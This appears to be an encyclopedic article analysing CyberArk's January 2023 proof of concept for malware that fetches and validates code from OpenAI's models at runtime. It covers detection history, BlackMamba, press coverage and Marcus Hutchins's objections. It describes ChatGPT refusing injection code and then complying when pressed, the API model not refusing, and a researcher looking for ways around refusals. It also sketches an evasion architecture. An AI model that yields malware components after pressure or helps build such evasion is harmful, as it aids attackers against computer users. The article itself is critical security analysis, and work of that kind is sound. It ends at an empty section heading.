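# CyberArk's January 2023 demonstration of polymorphic malware written with ChatGPT

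## Changing code, malware detection and ChatGPT before January 2023

On 17 January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Eran Shimony and Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk published a blog post titled *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware*. They claimed that an attacker could easily use ChatGPT to create polymorphic malware, which is malicious software whose code differs from copy to copy while it does the same thing. They wrote that such malware could "easily evade security products" at very little cost to the attacker. The next month, the malware analyst Marcus Hutchins replied in *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime*, on his site MalwareTech, that claims of this sort were "either misleading or false". The disagreement continued after that version of ChatGPT was superseded, because criminals went on to try the tools.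 OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts, apparently run by Russian-speaking criminal groups, that OpenAI banned for using ChatGPT to develop malware and features for evading detection. Some real malware now also queries a language model while it runs, roughly as Shimony and Tsarfati proposed.

### Signatures, and how changing code defeats them

Signature detection, the oldest way to recognise malware, matches a file or a fragment of code against known patterns. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) defines a signature as a sequence of bytes, not necessarily adjacent, whose presence in a program identifies an infection with as little doubt as possible. An analyst extracts the pattern from a captured sample, the antivirus company sends it to its customers, and the scanner on each machine compares files with it. This takes little computing power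 and rarely raises a false alarm. However, a signature captures only one way of writing a program, and a programmer can nearly always write the same program another way.

Hutchins gives a small, harmless example on MalwareTech. Suppose a program needs to put the number 2 in a register, one of the small stores a processor uses for arithmetic. It can load 2 directly, load 1 and add 1, set the register to zero and add 1 twice, or load 3 and subtract 1. The register holds 2 in every case, so the rest of the program works the same way. But the four versions are different bytes in the file, so a pattern written for the first misses the other three.

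A defender could write three more patterns, but there are practically unlimited other ways to get 2, and a real program contains thousands of such steps. If only twenty of them had four interchangeable forms each, the program could be written in 4<sup>20</sup> ways, or about 1.1 trillion.

The number of variants can be a misleading measure of how hard a virus is to detect, because a scanner can find every variant if a long enough piece of code stays constant. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001), a paper by two antivirus researchers at Symantec, describes a virus that shuffled its eight subroutines into any of 8! = 40,320 orders, and a later one with ten subroutines and 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Scanners could still find both by searching for fixed strings, since reordering the subroutines didn't change the code inside them.

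### Watching what a program does

Behavioural detection recognises malware by what a program does when it runs, whatever its code looks like. Ransomware has to open the victim's files, encrypt them and replace the originals with the encrypted versions. A security product can watch for a process doing this to hundreds of documents in a few minutes, however the programmer wrote the encryption routine.

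A related defence runs the suspect file safely in an emulator (a software imitation of a processor) or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). Beaucamps credits Eugene Kaspersky with working out the emulation method in 1992. The scanner lets the program execute a set number of instructions, then examines the memory the program has used. If code hidden in the file has unpacked itself by then, an ordinary signature will match it.

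Hutchins slightly overstates the case in writing that behavioural detection, emulation and sandboxing are not vulnerable to polymorphism at all. Rewritten code has the same final effect, but if it uses different operating-system functions to achieve it, some of the behaviour a monitor records will change. Emulation also takes processor time, and a scanner on a computer in use cannot spend long on each file. Beaucamps lists several tricks that virus writers used to exploit this limit or to try to detect the emulator.

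Virus detection also has theoretical limits. Fred Cohen showed in 1984 that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. Diomidis Spinellis later proved that detecting polymorphic viruses of bounded length is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the virus gets longer. Both results concern the hardest possible cases, not how often commercial products catch actual viruses. Those products have done fairly well against most of the viruses that people have written.

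### What "polymorphic" means

Part of the later dispute was about the word "polymorphic", which has a stricter sense than the one given above. In the strict sense, a polymorphic virus carries its working part, the body, in encrypted form, along with a decryptor, a short routine that unlocks the body when the file runs. Each new copy has a newly written decryptor and a differently encrypted body, so neither part has a fixed pattern in the file. The decrypted body, however, never changes. Ször and Ferrie explain that emulators did so well because at some moment during the run the decrypted body, or enough of it, is in memory, and the scanner can take a snapshot. They use the existence of that moment to decide whether a virus counts as polymorphic in the traditional sense.

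A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole program in each generation, so it needs no decryptor, and a snapshot of its memory shows new code every time. A strictly polymorphic virus makes the kind of substitution in Hutchins's example only in its decryptor, while a metamorphic virus makes it throughout the program. Ferrie (2013), in *Read the Transcript*, ranks metamorphism a step above polymorphism and calls it the apparent "holy grail for virus writers". The metamorphic virus he analysed was written in JavaScript, so the technique had spread to scripting languages by 2013.

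Shimony uses the word more loosely. In a podcast of 1 February 2023, CyberArk's *Hacking ChatGPT* (2023), he describes polymorphic code as the same algorithm made up of different instructions and functions. His example is a keylogger, a program that records what the victim types. Each time he asks ChatGPT for one, he gets different code that does the same thing. His account includes no encrypted body or decryptor, and the rewriting happens on OpenAI's servers. The abstract of a talk that CyberArk's researchers gave that April, HITB's *ChatGPT* (2023), uses the word even more loosely, to include malware that keeps changing its behaviour as well as its appearance.

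Hutchins argues that malware that depends on an outside service for its new code isn't polymorphic, because polymorphic malware rewrites itself. He is right about the traditional usage. But code that a model writes afresh on each request is closer to metamorphic malware than to strictly polymorphic malware, because it has no constant encrypted body for an emulator to expose. The defeat of the polymorphic viruses of the 1990s therefore doesn't by itself show that CyberArk's variant would fail. Malware that is polymorphic only in the looser sense has no special advantage against behavioural detection either, since a keylogger must still record keystrokes however its code is written.

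### From the first polymorphic viruses to crypting services

The technique was more than thirty years old when CyberArk used it. The Cascade virus of 1988 encrypted its body but kept the same decryptor in every copy, so scanners could look for the decryptor. In 1990, Mark Washburn's Chameleon family varied the decryptor as well. According to Beaucamps, this shook the antivirus industry because fixed signatures no longer worked against the family.

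Two years later, virus writers gained polymorphic engines, ready-made components that anyone could attach to their own virus. Toolkits for assembling whole viruses appeared soon after, and thousands of new viruses followed. The best-known engine was the Dark Avenger Mutation Engine, or MtE. Ször and Ferrie recall tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some of the files infected by MtE-based viruses, occasionally as many as 10%. If a user restored only the files that the scanner had flagged, the virus could spread again from the missed ones until it had infected everything on the machine and the scanner detected none of it.

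Emulation reversed this over the following years. In 2001 Ször and Ferrie wrote that most polymorphic viruses "are considered boring". They noted that a virus writer might spend weeks or months on a new one, while a researcher could often deal with it in a few minutes to a few days.

Virus writers had meanwhile moved on to metamorphism. Beaucamps dates the first examples to 1997, when the Tiny Mutation Compiler carried a compiler and its own encrypted source code, and rebuilt itself with changes each time it ran. Another virus, Win32/Apparition, also carried its source but used whatever compiler it found on the victim's computer. These two, rather than Chameleon or MtE, are the closest precedents for CyberArk's idea because they produced new code from source on the infected machine. A language model can rewrite code much more flexibly, but the malware has to connect to somebody else's server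 to use it.

Beaucamps considered MetaPHOR, which appeared in 2002 and could infect both Windows and Linux files, the most advanced metamorphic virus. He expected such methods to make the protection then in use obsolete. But he conceded that few viruses used them, and that those that did were often buggy and easy to detect.

By 2023 criminals could pay crypting services to disguise malware. The customer supplies a finished malicious program and gets back a version that antivirus software is less likely to recognise. Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, describes these services as far better than anything in CyberArk's post, because their techniques target most modern antivirus technology as well as signatures. He gives no prices or success rates, so this is a practitioner's judgement. Crypting services still belong in the baseline for measuring uplift, the extra ability that an attacker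 gains from an AI system over what was already available. That baseline also included custom malware for sale on open hacking forums and thousands of free examples that could be found with a search engine.

### ChatGPT and the models OpenAI sold through its API

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and by the company's count a million people had used it within five days. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), the company made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that would rank highly. One aim was for ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests, but OpenAI admitted that it would still sometimes respond to harmful instructions.

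As a second safeguard, OpenAI ran text through its Moderation API, a classifier separate from the model, to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. Shimony and Tsarfati call whatever made ChatGPT refuse a request a "content filter", without distinguishing between the two safeguards. In August 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues) listed what the classifier was built to detect: sexual, hateful and violent content, and content promoting self-harm. Malicious code isn't on the list, so when the website refused to write it, the refusal most likely came from ChatGPT's own training.

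People used ChatGPT through a web page, while software developers paid to use OpenAI's models through an API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. The newest of those models, text-davinci-003, came out on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT, according to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* Scale, a company that supplied human ratings for the model's training, explains that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback for this model too, building on the earlier InstructGPT models. OpenAI advertised the two closely related products differently. The improvements that Scale quotes from the announcement of text-davinci-003 are better writing, longer texts and more complex instructions, with no mention of refusals.

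OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT compares it with InstructGPT using a trick question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. ChatGPT's answer began with the fact that Columbus died in 1506, while InstructGPT's described the trip as real and said he had enjoyed it.

The code that Shimony and Tsarfati published sends its requests to text-davinci-003, although their post refers to the "ChatGPT API" throughout. No official ChatGPT API existed at the time. On 16 January 2023, the day before the post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT "will be coming to our API", as Virtualization Review's *Azure OpenAI Service Opens Up, ChatGPT On Tap* (2023) reported. The API was released on 1 March, and until then ChatGPT had been available only through its web page, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023). OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Introducing APIs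 for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, describes the new model, gpt-3.5-turbo, as the one used in ChatGPT and mentions early testers who had switched to it from text-davinci-003.

Shimony seems to have believed that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 were the same, since he says in the podcast that ChatGPT runs on an engine called "Davinci-003". This contradicts OpenAI's statement of 16 January, because ChatGPT was still to come to the API then, while text-davinci-003 had been available there for seven weeks.

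Developers who used the API faced fewer obstacles than people who used the website. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* records that from 9 November 2022 the company no longer required developers to register their applications, and relied on a mix of automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Such monitoring can get an account closed afterwards, but it doesn't necessarily stop an answer from being sent. The moderation classifier was a free, separate service that developers' own software had to call. An attacker would have no reason to call it, and it didn't check for malware.

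Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, was stricter. Customers had to apply and describe their intended use, and Microsoft's filters always checked both requests and answers, though they screened for abusive, hateful and offensive content. CyberArk's published code sent its requests directly to OpenAI, not through Azure.

Shimony and Tsarfati reported that the API "bypasses every content filter there is" and said it was unclear why. The most likely explanation is that they had switched to a different model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had not presented as trained to refuse, on a service that left filtering to the developer. Nobody can now check this by running their code as published, because OpenAI scheduled that model for withdrawal on 4 January 2024.

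## What CyberArk Labs built and what it published

CyberArk Labs is the research group of CyberArk, a company that sells tools for controlling who can log in to what. Its post of 17 January 2023 contains screenshots of ChatGPT's answers, some Python code with a sample of the output, and a description of a malicious program that would get its code from OpenAI. Shimony and Tsarfati showed that the models would write and rewrite malware components. They proposed a way for a program to fetch such components during an attack, but the post doesn't show a program doing so. They argued that the result would evade security products but published no test of this.

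### The code that the models wrote

On its website, ChatGPT first refused to write code for injection (making another running program execute one's own instructions), then complied when the researchers pressed it. It did not refuse when they used the API. Further screenshots show ChatGPT writing a function that lists files ransomware might target and another that encrypts a file.

As Shimony pointed out in CyberArk's podcast, none of these functions is malicious by itself. Browser toolbars and the writing assistant Grammarly use code injection, and many ordinary applications start automatically after a reboot. A program is malware because of how its author combines such functions. Any content filter that judges one request at a time therefore has difficulty blocking malware, and much firmer refusals would not solve this.

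The published samples are weak evidence of working malware. Shimony and Tsarfati call the website's injection code "functional", but say in its caption that it "is not fully complete". The sample from the API looks more finished. It has a harmless placeholder where an attacker's payload would go, which is a sensible precaution in a public post. But it acts on its own process instead of the program the researchers named in their request.

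### Which product the API result concerns

The published code calls text-davinci-003, not ChatGPT. But ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* says the researchers used an unofficial open-source project that accessed ChatGPT through a reverse-engineered interface. If that were right, the result would be about ChatGPT.

The published code contradicts this, because it uses OpenAI's own Python package and names the model. The slides from the researchers' April talk, which HITB published, also treat text-davinci-003 separately from ChatGPT's gpt-3.5-turbo, and one reads "Text-Davinci-003 for the win". Shimony and Tsarfati may have tried the unofficial interface, but their published example doesn't use it.

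Others soon found the same gap. Check Point's *Cybercriminals Bypass ChatGPT Restrictions to Generate Malicious Content*, published on 7 February 2023, reports that OpenAI's API had "very few if any" measures against abuse. Criminals were already reselling access to it through Telegram bots. One seller gave customers 20 free queries and then charged $5.50 per hundred. TechTarget's *How hackers can abuse ChatGPT to create malware* identifies the model behind such bots as text-davinci-003. CyberArk's observation was therefore correct, but its researchers attributed it to the wrong product, a mistake that would not have mattered to an attacker who only wanted the code.

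### Two meanings of "mutation"

Shimony and Tsarfati use mutating code to mean two different things. One is asking the model to rewrite code it has already produced. They compare two versions of the injection code, which find their target in different ways and call different operating-system functions. They say the user can repeat this at will and get something unique every time. Two versions are weak evidence for that, and Hutchins objected on MalwareTech that rewriting some Python code slightly differently isn't polymorphism. An attacker could also do all the rewriting before sending anything out. Each copy would then contain ordinary malicious code, which a scanner could examine in the usual way.

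The other meaning is runtime generation, in which malware requests code or commands from a language model while running on the victim's machine. Shimony and Tsarfati present this as their contribution. They concede that using a chatbot to write ransomware components was already "well known", and they were interested in where the code was written. Malware developers normally build and test a program in private and then deliver it complete, so security software can find the harmful code in it. In the CyberArk design, the delivered program doesn't contain that code.

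The design has three parts. The malware on the victim's machine includes a Python interpreter, which can run code that arrives as text, and the logic for requesting and checking that code. The model runs on OpenAI's servers and returns one function per request, such as one that encrypts files. The command-and-control server, which is the attacker's computer, sends the malware its tasks and determines whether the code the malware has received is good enough to use.

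### Why the code needed testing

Shimony said in CyberArk's podcast that the code ChatGPT writes does not always work as intended. Because no programmer is at the victim's computer to notice and correct faulty code, the researchers added a validation step. Shimony named this step and the continuous use of ChatGPT as the main difference from earlier work.

The post illustrates the step with file encryption. The malware tries the new function on a test file whose contents the attacker knows, and sends the result to the command-and-control server. The attack goes ahead if the server can decrypt the result; otherwise, the malware requests another function and tests that. In place of this exchange, the code in the post has a much simpler loop that queries the model again after an error. The example as published prints the model's answer without running it.

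Trend Micro's *A Closer Look at ChatGPT's Role in Automated Malware Creation*, published later in 2023, gives some idea of how often the code would fail. The security company asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short scripts that carried out techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. About 48% of the scripts failed to do what it asked, 10% partly succeeded and 42% fully succeeded. The success rate was 77% for techniques that gather information about a system, but only 20% for techniques meant to evade defences.

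If each function had a 42% chance of working, independently of the others, malware that needed four functions would get all four right at the first attempt only about 3% of the time (0.42<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.031). If it could test each function and ask again after a failure, it would need about 2.4 requests per function on average, which is few enough to make the validation step look like a good idea.

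However, every script that Trend Micro tested needed changes before it ran properly, sometimes only to a file path or an address and sometimes to the logic. Asking again doesn't help if none of the answers works unedited. Trend Micro used a different model and scripting language from CyberArk, so its figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the loop was harder to get working than the post implies.

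### The evidence for evasion

Shimony and Tsarfati write that such malware can "easily evade security products", but they name no product that they tested and give no detection rate. ITPro reported that the malware could evade most of the products they had tested it against, but it didn't name the products either. Shimony told the site, "Most anti-malware products are not aware of the malware." That is true of almost any newly written malware that hasn't been released, because antivirus companies have had no sample of it. His statement doesn't show how well the program would evade behavioural detection.

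The argument for evasion is reasonable up to a point, since a scanner can't match a signature to code that isn't in the file. But the file must contain the interpreter, the request logic and the validation logic, which stay the same from copy to copy unless the attacker varies them too. Antivirus companies could write a signature for that constant part, as they did for the constant decryptor of the Cascade virus. The researchers also say that the program often contains no suspicious logic in memory. This can be true only between tasks, because the fetched code has to be in memory to run, and behavioural detection doesn't depend on the code anyway.

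Network traffic is another weak point. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that the researchers hadn't explained how the malware would regularly call ChatGPT undetected. They had written only that there were several discreet ways to communicate with the command-and-control server, and that they would say more in future. Shimony argued on CyberArk's podcast that the traffic to OpenAI would not look malicious, but his most specific advice to defenders in the same interview was to look for that traffic.

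When the host asked which systems they had tested the program on, Shimony answered loosely that it could work on every operating system, because Python does. ITPro mentions only Windows testing. The injection sample in the post depends on Windows functions, so it would not run on a Mac, though the framework might.

The post ends with a postscript, possibly a joke, that attributes the text to an AI, so it may be unwise to rely too heavily on any single phrase.

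### How much of the work was human

According to the post, attackers can do all this with "very little effort or investment". The financial cost was indeed small. When OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo, it priced the model at $0.002 per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and described this as ten times cheaper than its existing GPT-3.5 models. That puts text-davinci-003 at about two cents per thousand tokens, and a thousand tokens is roughly the longest answer that CyberArk's published code would accept. Dozens of failed attempts would have cost no more than a dollar or two.

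In CyberArk's podcast, recorded in the week of the post and released on 1 February 2023, Shimony said that the program had taken several weeks of part-time work. He is a principal security researcher who had experience both developing and analysing malware, and he believed that more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities were credited to him. The researchers supplied the program's skeleton, which he called its "brain section", the validation logic and the module for communicating with the command-and-control server. ChatGPT supplied the functions for code injection, keylogging, encryption and persistence (surviving a reboot).

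The model wrote the standard components, of which free examples already existed, and experienced people wrote the parts that made the program unusual. Shimony said that the model gave them a lot of code "for free" and saved him much time, which is believable, particularly as he doesn't program full-time. He also thought that a state or a criminal organisation could do more in less time. But he and Tsarfati didn't compare their weeks of work with the time the program would have taken without a model, and they didn't have a novice try it. Their experience is therefore evidence about what experts could build with the tool, but little evidence about whether it would enable someone without their skills to become an attacker.

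### Why they published, and what they advised

Shimony thought it "kind of good" that they had made the malware, because he preferred that defenders discover the method before criminals did. He hoped that publishing would give security companies time to develop countermeasures. The post similarly gives raising awareness and encouraging research as reasons.

He also reported the matter to OpenAI through the ChatGPT channel on the chat platform Discord. He had joined the channel in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, when he was looking for ways around its refusals, and had reported some of those workarounds there too. He thought the researchers had no legal duty to notify OpenAI, since they had done nothing illegal, but he considered it important to point out that people could use ChatGPT this way.

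He advised organisations to monitor which programs contact OpenAI. An employee using ChatGPT in a browser was no cause for alarm, he said, but another process on a Windows or Mac computer communicating with OpenAI's servers was "pretty worrisome" unless the organisation knew why. This test was practical in January 2023, when few desktop programs had a reason to call a language model, but it becomes less useful as more legitimate software does so. He also recommended the usual precautions against malware, such as keeping security products and operating systems up to date, and admitted that he had nothing else to suggest.

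### ChattyCaty

On 21 April 2023 Shimony and Tsarfati presented the program at Hack in the Box, a security conference in Amsterdam. It now had a name, spelled "ChatyCaty" in the conference abstract and "ChattyCaty" in the slides. The January post had described a "proposed method", but according to the abstract, on the conference's site, the researchers had "produced an advanced malware" and ChatGPT eliminated the high cost of developing polymorphic code. The talk was to include live demonstrations, according to the slides, but neither the slides nor the post contains detection rates.

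The design also seems to have changed slightly. The HITB slides show a validator separate from the malware and the command-and-control server, and the abstract mentions testing modules in an isolated environment. In January, the test ran on the victim's machine and the server checked the result. If the testing moved elsewhere, the program became more reliable but also more conventional, since other malware already received finished, tested modules from its operator. The slides list validation scenarios among the main challenges, along with dependencies, the additional software libraries that generated code may need to run. They also include a proposal for the future, "creating a bank", presumably of modules that had already worked.

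Shimony and Tsarfati released source code. They had said in January that they aimed to publish some of it for learning purposes, and the last slide of the April talk refers to the original post and a code repository, "ChattyCaty Repo". In June 2023 Tsarfati told the trade publication CSO Online that ChattyCaty "is an open-source project" demonstrating an infrastructure for polymorphic programs. CSO Online described it as a template for many kinds of malware, including ransomware and programs that steal information.

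## Press coverage and the dispute over the claim in 2023

The first reports on CyberArk's post appeared the next day. Most journalists relayed the claims without consulting anyone outside the company. Their reports differed mainly in whether they described what attackers could do or what ChatGPT had already done.

### The first reports

Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Could Create Polymorphic Malware Wave, Researchers Warn* (2023), a short summary dated 18 January, has a conditional headline, but its text is less careful and credits ChatGPT with writing highly advanced malware that "actually contains no malicious code at all". Shimony and Tsarfati had used a similar phrase. The description makes sense only for the file as delivered, before it has fetched anything.

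Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *ChatGPT Creates Polymorphic Malware*, is unqualified, although the article's first sentence adds "reportedly". Shimony and Tsarfati wrote in their post that by querying ChatGPT continuously "it is possible to create a polymorphic program", but the magazine wrote that they "were able to create" one. They had built one, though the post didn't show it.

ITPro interviewed Shimony and described the malware package as something that "could be created". The article's subheading limits the claim of evasion to signature-based products, but its opening sentence extends it to "most anti-malware products".

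The Stack stayed closest to CyberArk's post, calling the scheme a proposed method. For the hidden communication, which the researchers had left unexplained, it cited a precedent in which affiliates of DarkSide, the ransomware group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, hid their command-and-control traffic in the messaging service Slack. Malware could therefore plausibly hide in traffic to a well-known service, but attackers could already do this without a language model.

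The most sensational report was Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Pretty Good at Writing Malware, It Turns Out*, with a subheading about malware "that will destroy your computer". Gizmodo concluded that ChatGPT could make hacking much easier for "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. Shimony and Tsarfati hadn't argued this, though they wrote that "everyone can ask the chatbot" for file-encrypting code.

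Only one of these outlets, eSecurity Planet, published an outside comment. Its 20 January article, *ChatGPT's Dark Side: An Endless Supply of Polymorphic Malware* (Goldman, 2023), quoted Jack Nichelson, the head of information security at Inversion6. Nichelson recommended security research, regular testing and monitoring, but gave no opinion on whether the malware would evade detection. His remark that other models, such as GPT-3, could pose the same threat was closer to the facts than most of the coverage, since CyberArk's published code called one of GPT-3's successors, not ChatGPT.

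### BlackMamba and the second wave

On 7 March 2023 the security company HYAS announced a similar proof of concept called BlackMamba. According to HYAS (2023), a harmless-looking program has an OpenAI language model write keylogger code each time it runs, executes the code in memory and sends the stolen keystrokes to a Microsoft Teams channel. Unlike CyberArk's design, BlackMamba has no command-and-control server to deliver the code. This removes one source of suspicious traffic, but also the server's check that the code works.

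HYAS reported a test of its malware, which CyberArk had not done in its post. According to Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023), the company ran BlackMamba against an "industry leading" endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which watches activity on each computer for signs of an attack. The product often raised no alerts. The word "often" suggests that it caught the malware some of the time, but Dark Reading gives neither the product's name nor the number of runs. It also mentions no comparison with a newly written keylogger whose code stayed the same, which would be needed to tell whether the changing code made any difference.

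SentinelOne, a competitor in the EDR market, pointed out in *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware* that attackers had already hidden traffic in services such as Dropbox and Pastebin, and had long kept malicious code in memory to avoid writing it to disk. It argued that neither technique, with or without polymorphism, would get past a good security product. It named its own product as one that could detect such behaviour, and ended by inviting readers to request a demonstration. The article mentions that the company tested ChatGPT-generated malware, but its text gives no detection rates.

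Later coverage merged the two demonstrations. In *ChatGPT Can Generate Mutating Malware That Evades Modern Security Techniques*, an article for the computing site Tom's Hardware, Hill wrote that malware of this kind was "almost impossible to catch" with EDR. She described CyberArk's program as avoiding the more modern techniques for detecting malicious behaviour, which was roughly what HYAS claimed for BlackMamba. CyberArk's specific claims concerned signatures and one Windows scanning interface, so its program's reputation for defeating behavioural detection came partly from HYAS's test. Hill did add that both were only proofs of concept.

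CSO Online also paired them in June, but it sought outside opinions. Mackenzie Jackson of the security company GitGuardian told the site that ChatGPT lowered the bar for attackers, although the malware it could be tricked into producing was "far from ground-breaking".

The claim also reached reference works and public institutions. The University of Illinois's Information Trust Institute's *Can ChatGPT write malware?* repeats as fact that the researchers created malware that could easily evade security products. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the demonstration in its online monitor of AI incidents and hazards under the title *Researchers Demonstrate ChatGPT's Ability to Generate Evasive Polymorphic Malware*. The entry is labelled "AI Incident" because, according to an explanation the site marks as AI-generated, the malware's ability to evade detection "constitutes a direct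 harm". "Hazard" would have been a better label, since CyberArk had attacked nobody and was demonstrating what might happen. The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official views.

### Hutchins's practical objections

Marcus Hutchins, who developed malware for about a decade and later became famous for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, listed five practical objections in his February article on MalwareTech.

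Hutchins wrote that ChatGPT struggled to produce functional code and that even the example in the post failed. He had a point about the published samples, but CyberArk's validation step partly addresses his broader objection about ChatGPT.

CyberArk's design also avoids the task that ChatGPT did worst in Hutchins's experiment, because it requests only separate functions from the model. *Reality check*, a sceptical CyberScoop report from early 2023, reports that Hutchins had a routine for encrypting files after hours of work, but that ChatGPT generally failed when he asked it to combine components into a complete program.

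Validation works less well for other components than for encryption. Hutchins also asked ChatGPT for a program to steal cookies from the Chrome browser. The code looked in the wrong folder, could not read the file's format and ignored its encryption. When malware collects data whose contents are unknown in advance, there is no correct answer to check the result against, and asking again helps little if the model keeps making the same mistake about the format. Code can also pass a test and still be faulty. Trend Micro found errors in 43% of the scripts it had ChatGPT write, including some that performed the requested task.

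Hutchins's stronger objection was that modern products don't depend on signatures. In a CyberArk podcast recorded before Hutchins's article, Shimony had said that "many security products are based on signatures". Both men can be right, because a product may use signatures as one layer of defence among several. Getting past that layer would then help an attacker but not be enough on its own.

In the body of their post, Shimony and Tsarfati call the malware highly evasive to products that rely on signature-based detection. They leave out that condition in the summary at the top, and Hutchins's objection applies most strongly there. They also claim that because the malware runs Python code, it could bypass the Anti-Malware Scanning Interface, through which Windows programs can submit scripts to an antivirus product. Hutchins doesn't discuss this claim. Even if it is right, a product could still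 detect the code's behaviour. Trend Micro concluded later in 2023 that using a model to rewrite malware could undermine detection by file hash (a fingerprint of a file's exact contents), but that behavioural detection "would likely still succeed".

Windows doesn't normally include Python, so an attacker has to bundle the script with the software needed to run it. Hutchins argued that changing the script achieves little because the bundling tool wraps every version in the same loader. An attacker could get a better result by encrypting the contents with a different key each time.

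Hutchins makes a good objection to writing many versions in advance and sending each out in a package, but it doesn't address the runtime design, which keeps the malicious functions out of the package. A changing encryption key would also leave the decrypted code exposed to emulators. He is right, however, that the packaging gives scanners something constant to look for.

The scheme fails if OpenAI blocks it. Hutchins called the process convoluted, with several points of failure, and noted that it relies on OpenAI not noticing the abuse. Shimony and Tsarfati don't say what the malware would do if OpenAI closed the account. The API requires a key, which the malware would have to carry or obtain from its operator. If many copies shared one key, an analyst who captured a single copy could report the key to OpenAI, which could then cut off all of them. The operator could supply a new key or switch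 to another model, but only through the kind of control channel that defenders already look for. This dependence was a serious drawback, but some criminals and state hackers later accepted it.

The objection that the post leaves most open is that crypting services already do better. Shimony and Tsarfati describe their method as cheap and evasive but don't compare it with these services. Unlike crypting, their runtime design lets the operator request new functions after infection. But ordinary malware also downloads new modules from its operator, who can test them first. CyberArk needed to show an advantage over crypting combined with downloaded modules, and published no such comparison.

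### The quarrel over the word

Hutchins complained that the program isn't polymorphic, because an outside service does the rewriting. His complaint doesn't affect these five objections, since what people call the program doesn't change how well a scanner does against it.

The word "polymorphic" affected how people understood the claim. Gizmodo cited a definition from the security company CrowdStrike, in which a polymorphic virus changes its appearance "through new decryption routines", and then described CyberArk's malware as able to "cryptographically shapeshift". CyberArk's malware does not work that way. HYAS called BlackMamba "truly polymorphic" because it generates new keylogging code at each run, although Hutchins's definition would exclude it for the same reason it excludes CyberArk's program.

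Hutchins has kept to his practical argument. In an interview for *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), he said that the industry moved to behavioural detection precisely because attackers could alter code so easily, and that AI doesn't make self-rewriting code much easier to build. By then Hutchins worked for Expel, the security company that published the interview.

### Could novices use it?

Gizmodo's remark about script kiddies raised a question that CyberArk hadn't tested: whether ChatGPT gave people without programming skills an ability they had lacked. The best-known evidence came from criminal forums. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January, eleven days before CyberArk's post, describes three cases:

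- On 21 December 2022 a user called USDoD posted what he said was his first ever script, and confirmed that OpenAI had helped him finish it. It was a jumble of encryption and decryption functions that someone could turn into ransomware after fixing its errors.
- On 29 December another user shared a program that searched for 12 common types of file, compressed them and uploaded them to a server. Check Point confirmed that it was a basic information stealer. It sent the files without encryption, so third parties might have been able to read them too.
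- On New Year's Eve a third user showed how to write scripts for an illegal online marketplace. His example fetched current cryptocurrency prices.

Check Point concluded that "many cybercriminals using OpenAI have no development skills at all". Its three cases barely support this. The stealer's author had already shared several tools and seemed technically capable, and Check Point says little about the skills of the marketplace author. Only USDoD was clearly new to programming, and he was an established criminal who sold stolen databases. Check Point reported no victims in any of the cases. Schneier (2023), in *ChatGPT-Written Malware*, nevertheless wrote on his security blog that "we are seeing ChatGPT-written malware in the wild", although "in the wild" usually refers to malware found in real attacks. One of his readers, Stéphane Bortzmeyer, replied that ChatGPT made big mistakes that only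 an expert could spot, and that the report looked like an attempt to profit from public interest.

Hutchins called such forum posts circular reporting. He argued that security companies had spent months advertising ChatGPT as a hacking tool, so criminals discussed it, and people then cited the discussions as proof. He compared this to announcing that he had hidden a million dollars in a can of supermarket beans, then citing the people who searched for it as evidence that the money existed. In his experience, the posts came from people selling access to ChatGPT, programmers seeking attention, or beginners asking why their code didn't work.

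Check Point's three cases are older than CyberArk's post, so the post can't have prompted them, though earlier publicity may have. Hutchins's explanation accounts for why people were posting, but the information stealer was real whatever its author's motive. His categories otherwise fit the cases fairly well, since the stealer's author could already program and USDoD was a beginner with a faulty script.

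Sergey Shykevich, a researcher at Check Point, was more cautious than his company's report about what novices could do with ChatGPT. He told CyberScoop that an attacker "has to know what exactly he wants", and that simply asking for malware wouldn't produce anything very useful. In December Check Point had used ChatGPT to build a whole attack, from the deceptive email to the malicious code, but had to prompt it to consider things that, in CyberScoop's view, only an expert programmer would think of. Hutchins made the same criticism of demonstrations generally, saying that skilled people don't notice how much they contribute and that someone with no programming experience "won't even know what prompts to give it".

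Others thought novices might benefit even without a complete program from ChatGPT. CyberScoop reported that the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future had found more than 1,500 references on closed forums and the dark web to using ChatGPT for malware and proof-of-concept code. That figure counts mentions rather than working programs, and the company noted that much of the code was already public. It still expected ChatGPT to lower the barrier for people who didn't know where to start. Drew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology worried that ChatGPT would guide more people through intrusions using existing tools, perhaps with no new malware. Hutchins's point that anyone could find malware with a search engine doesn't fully answer this concern, because a beginner may need help choosing and using the results.

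### What it offered experts

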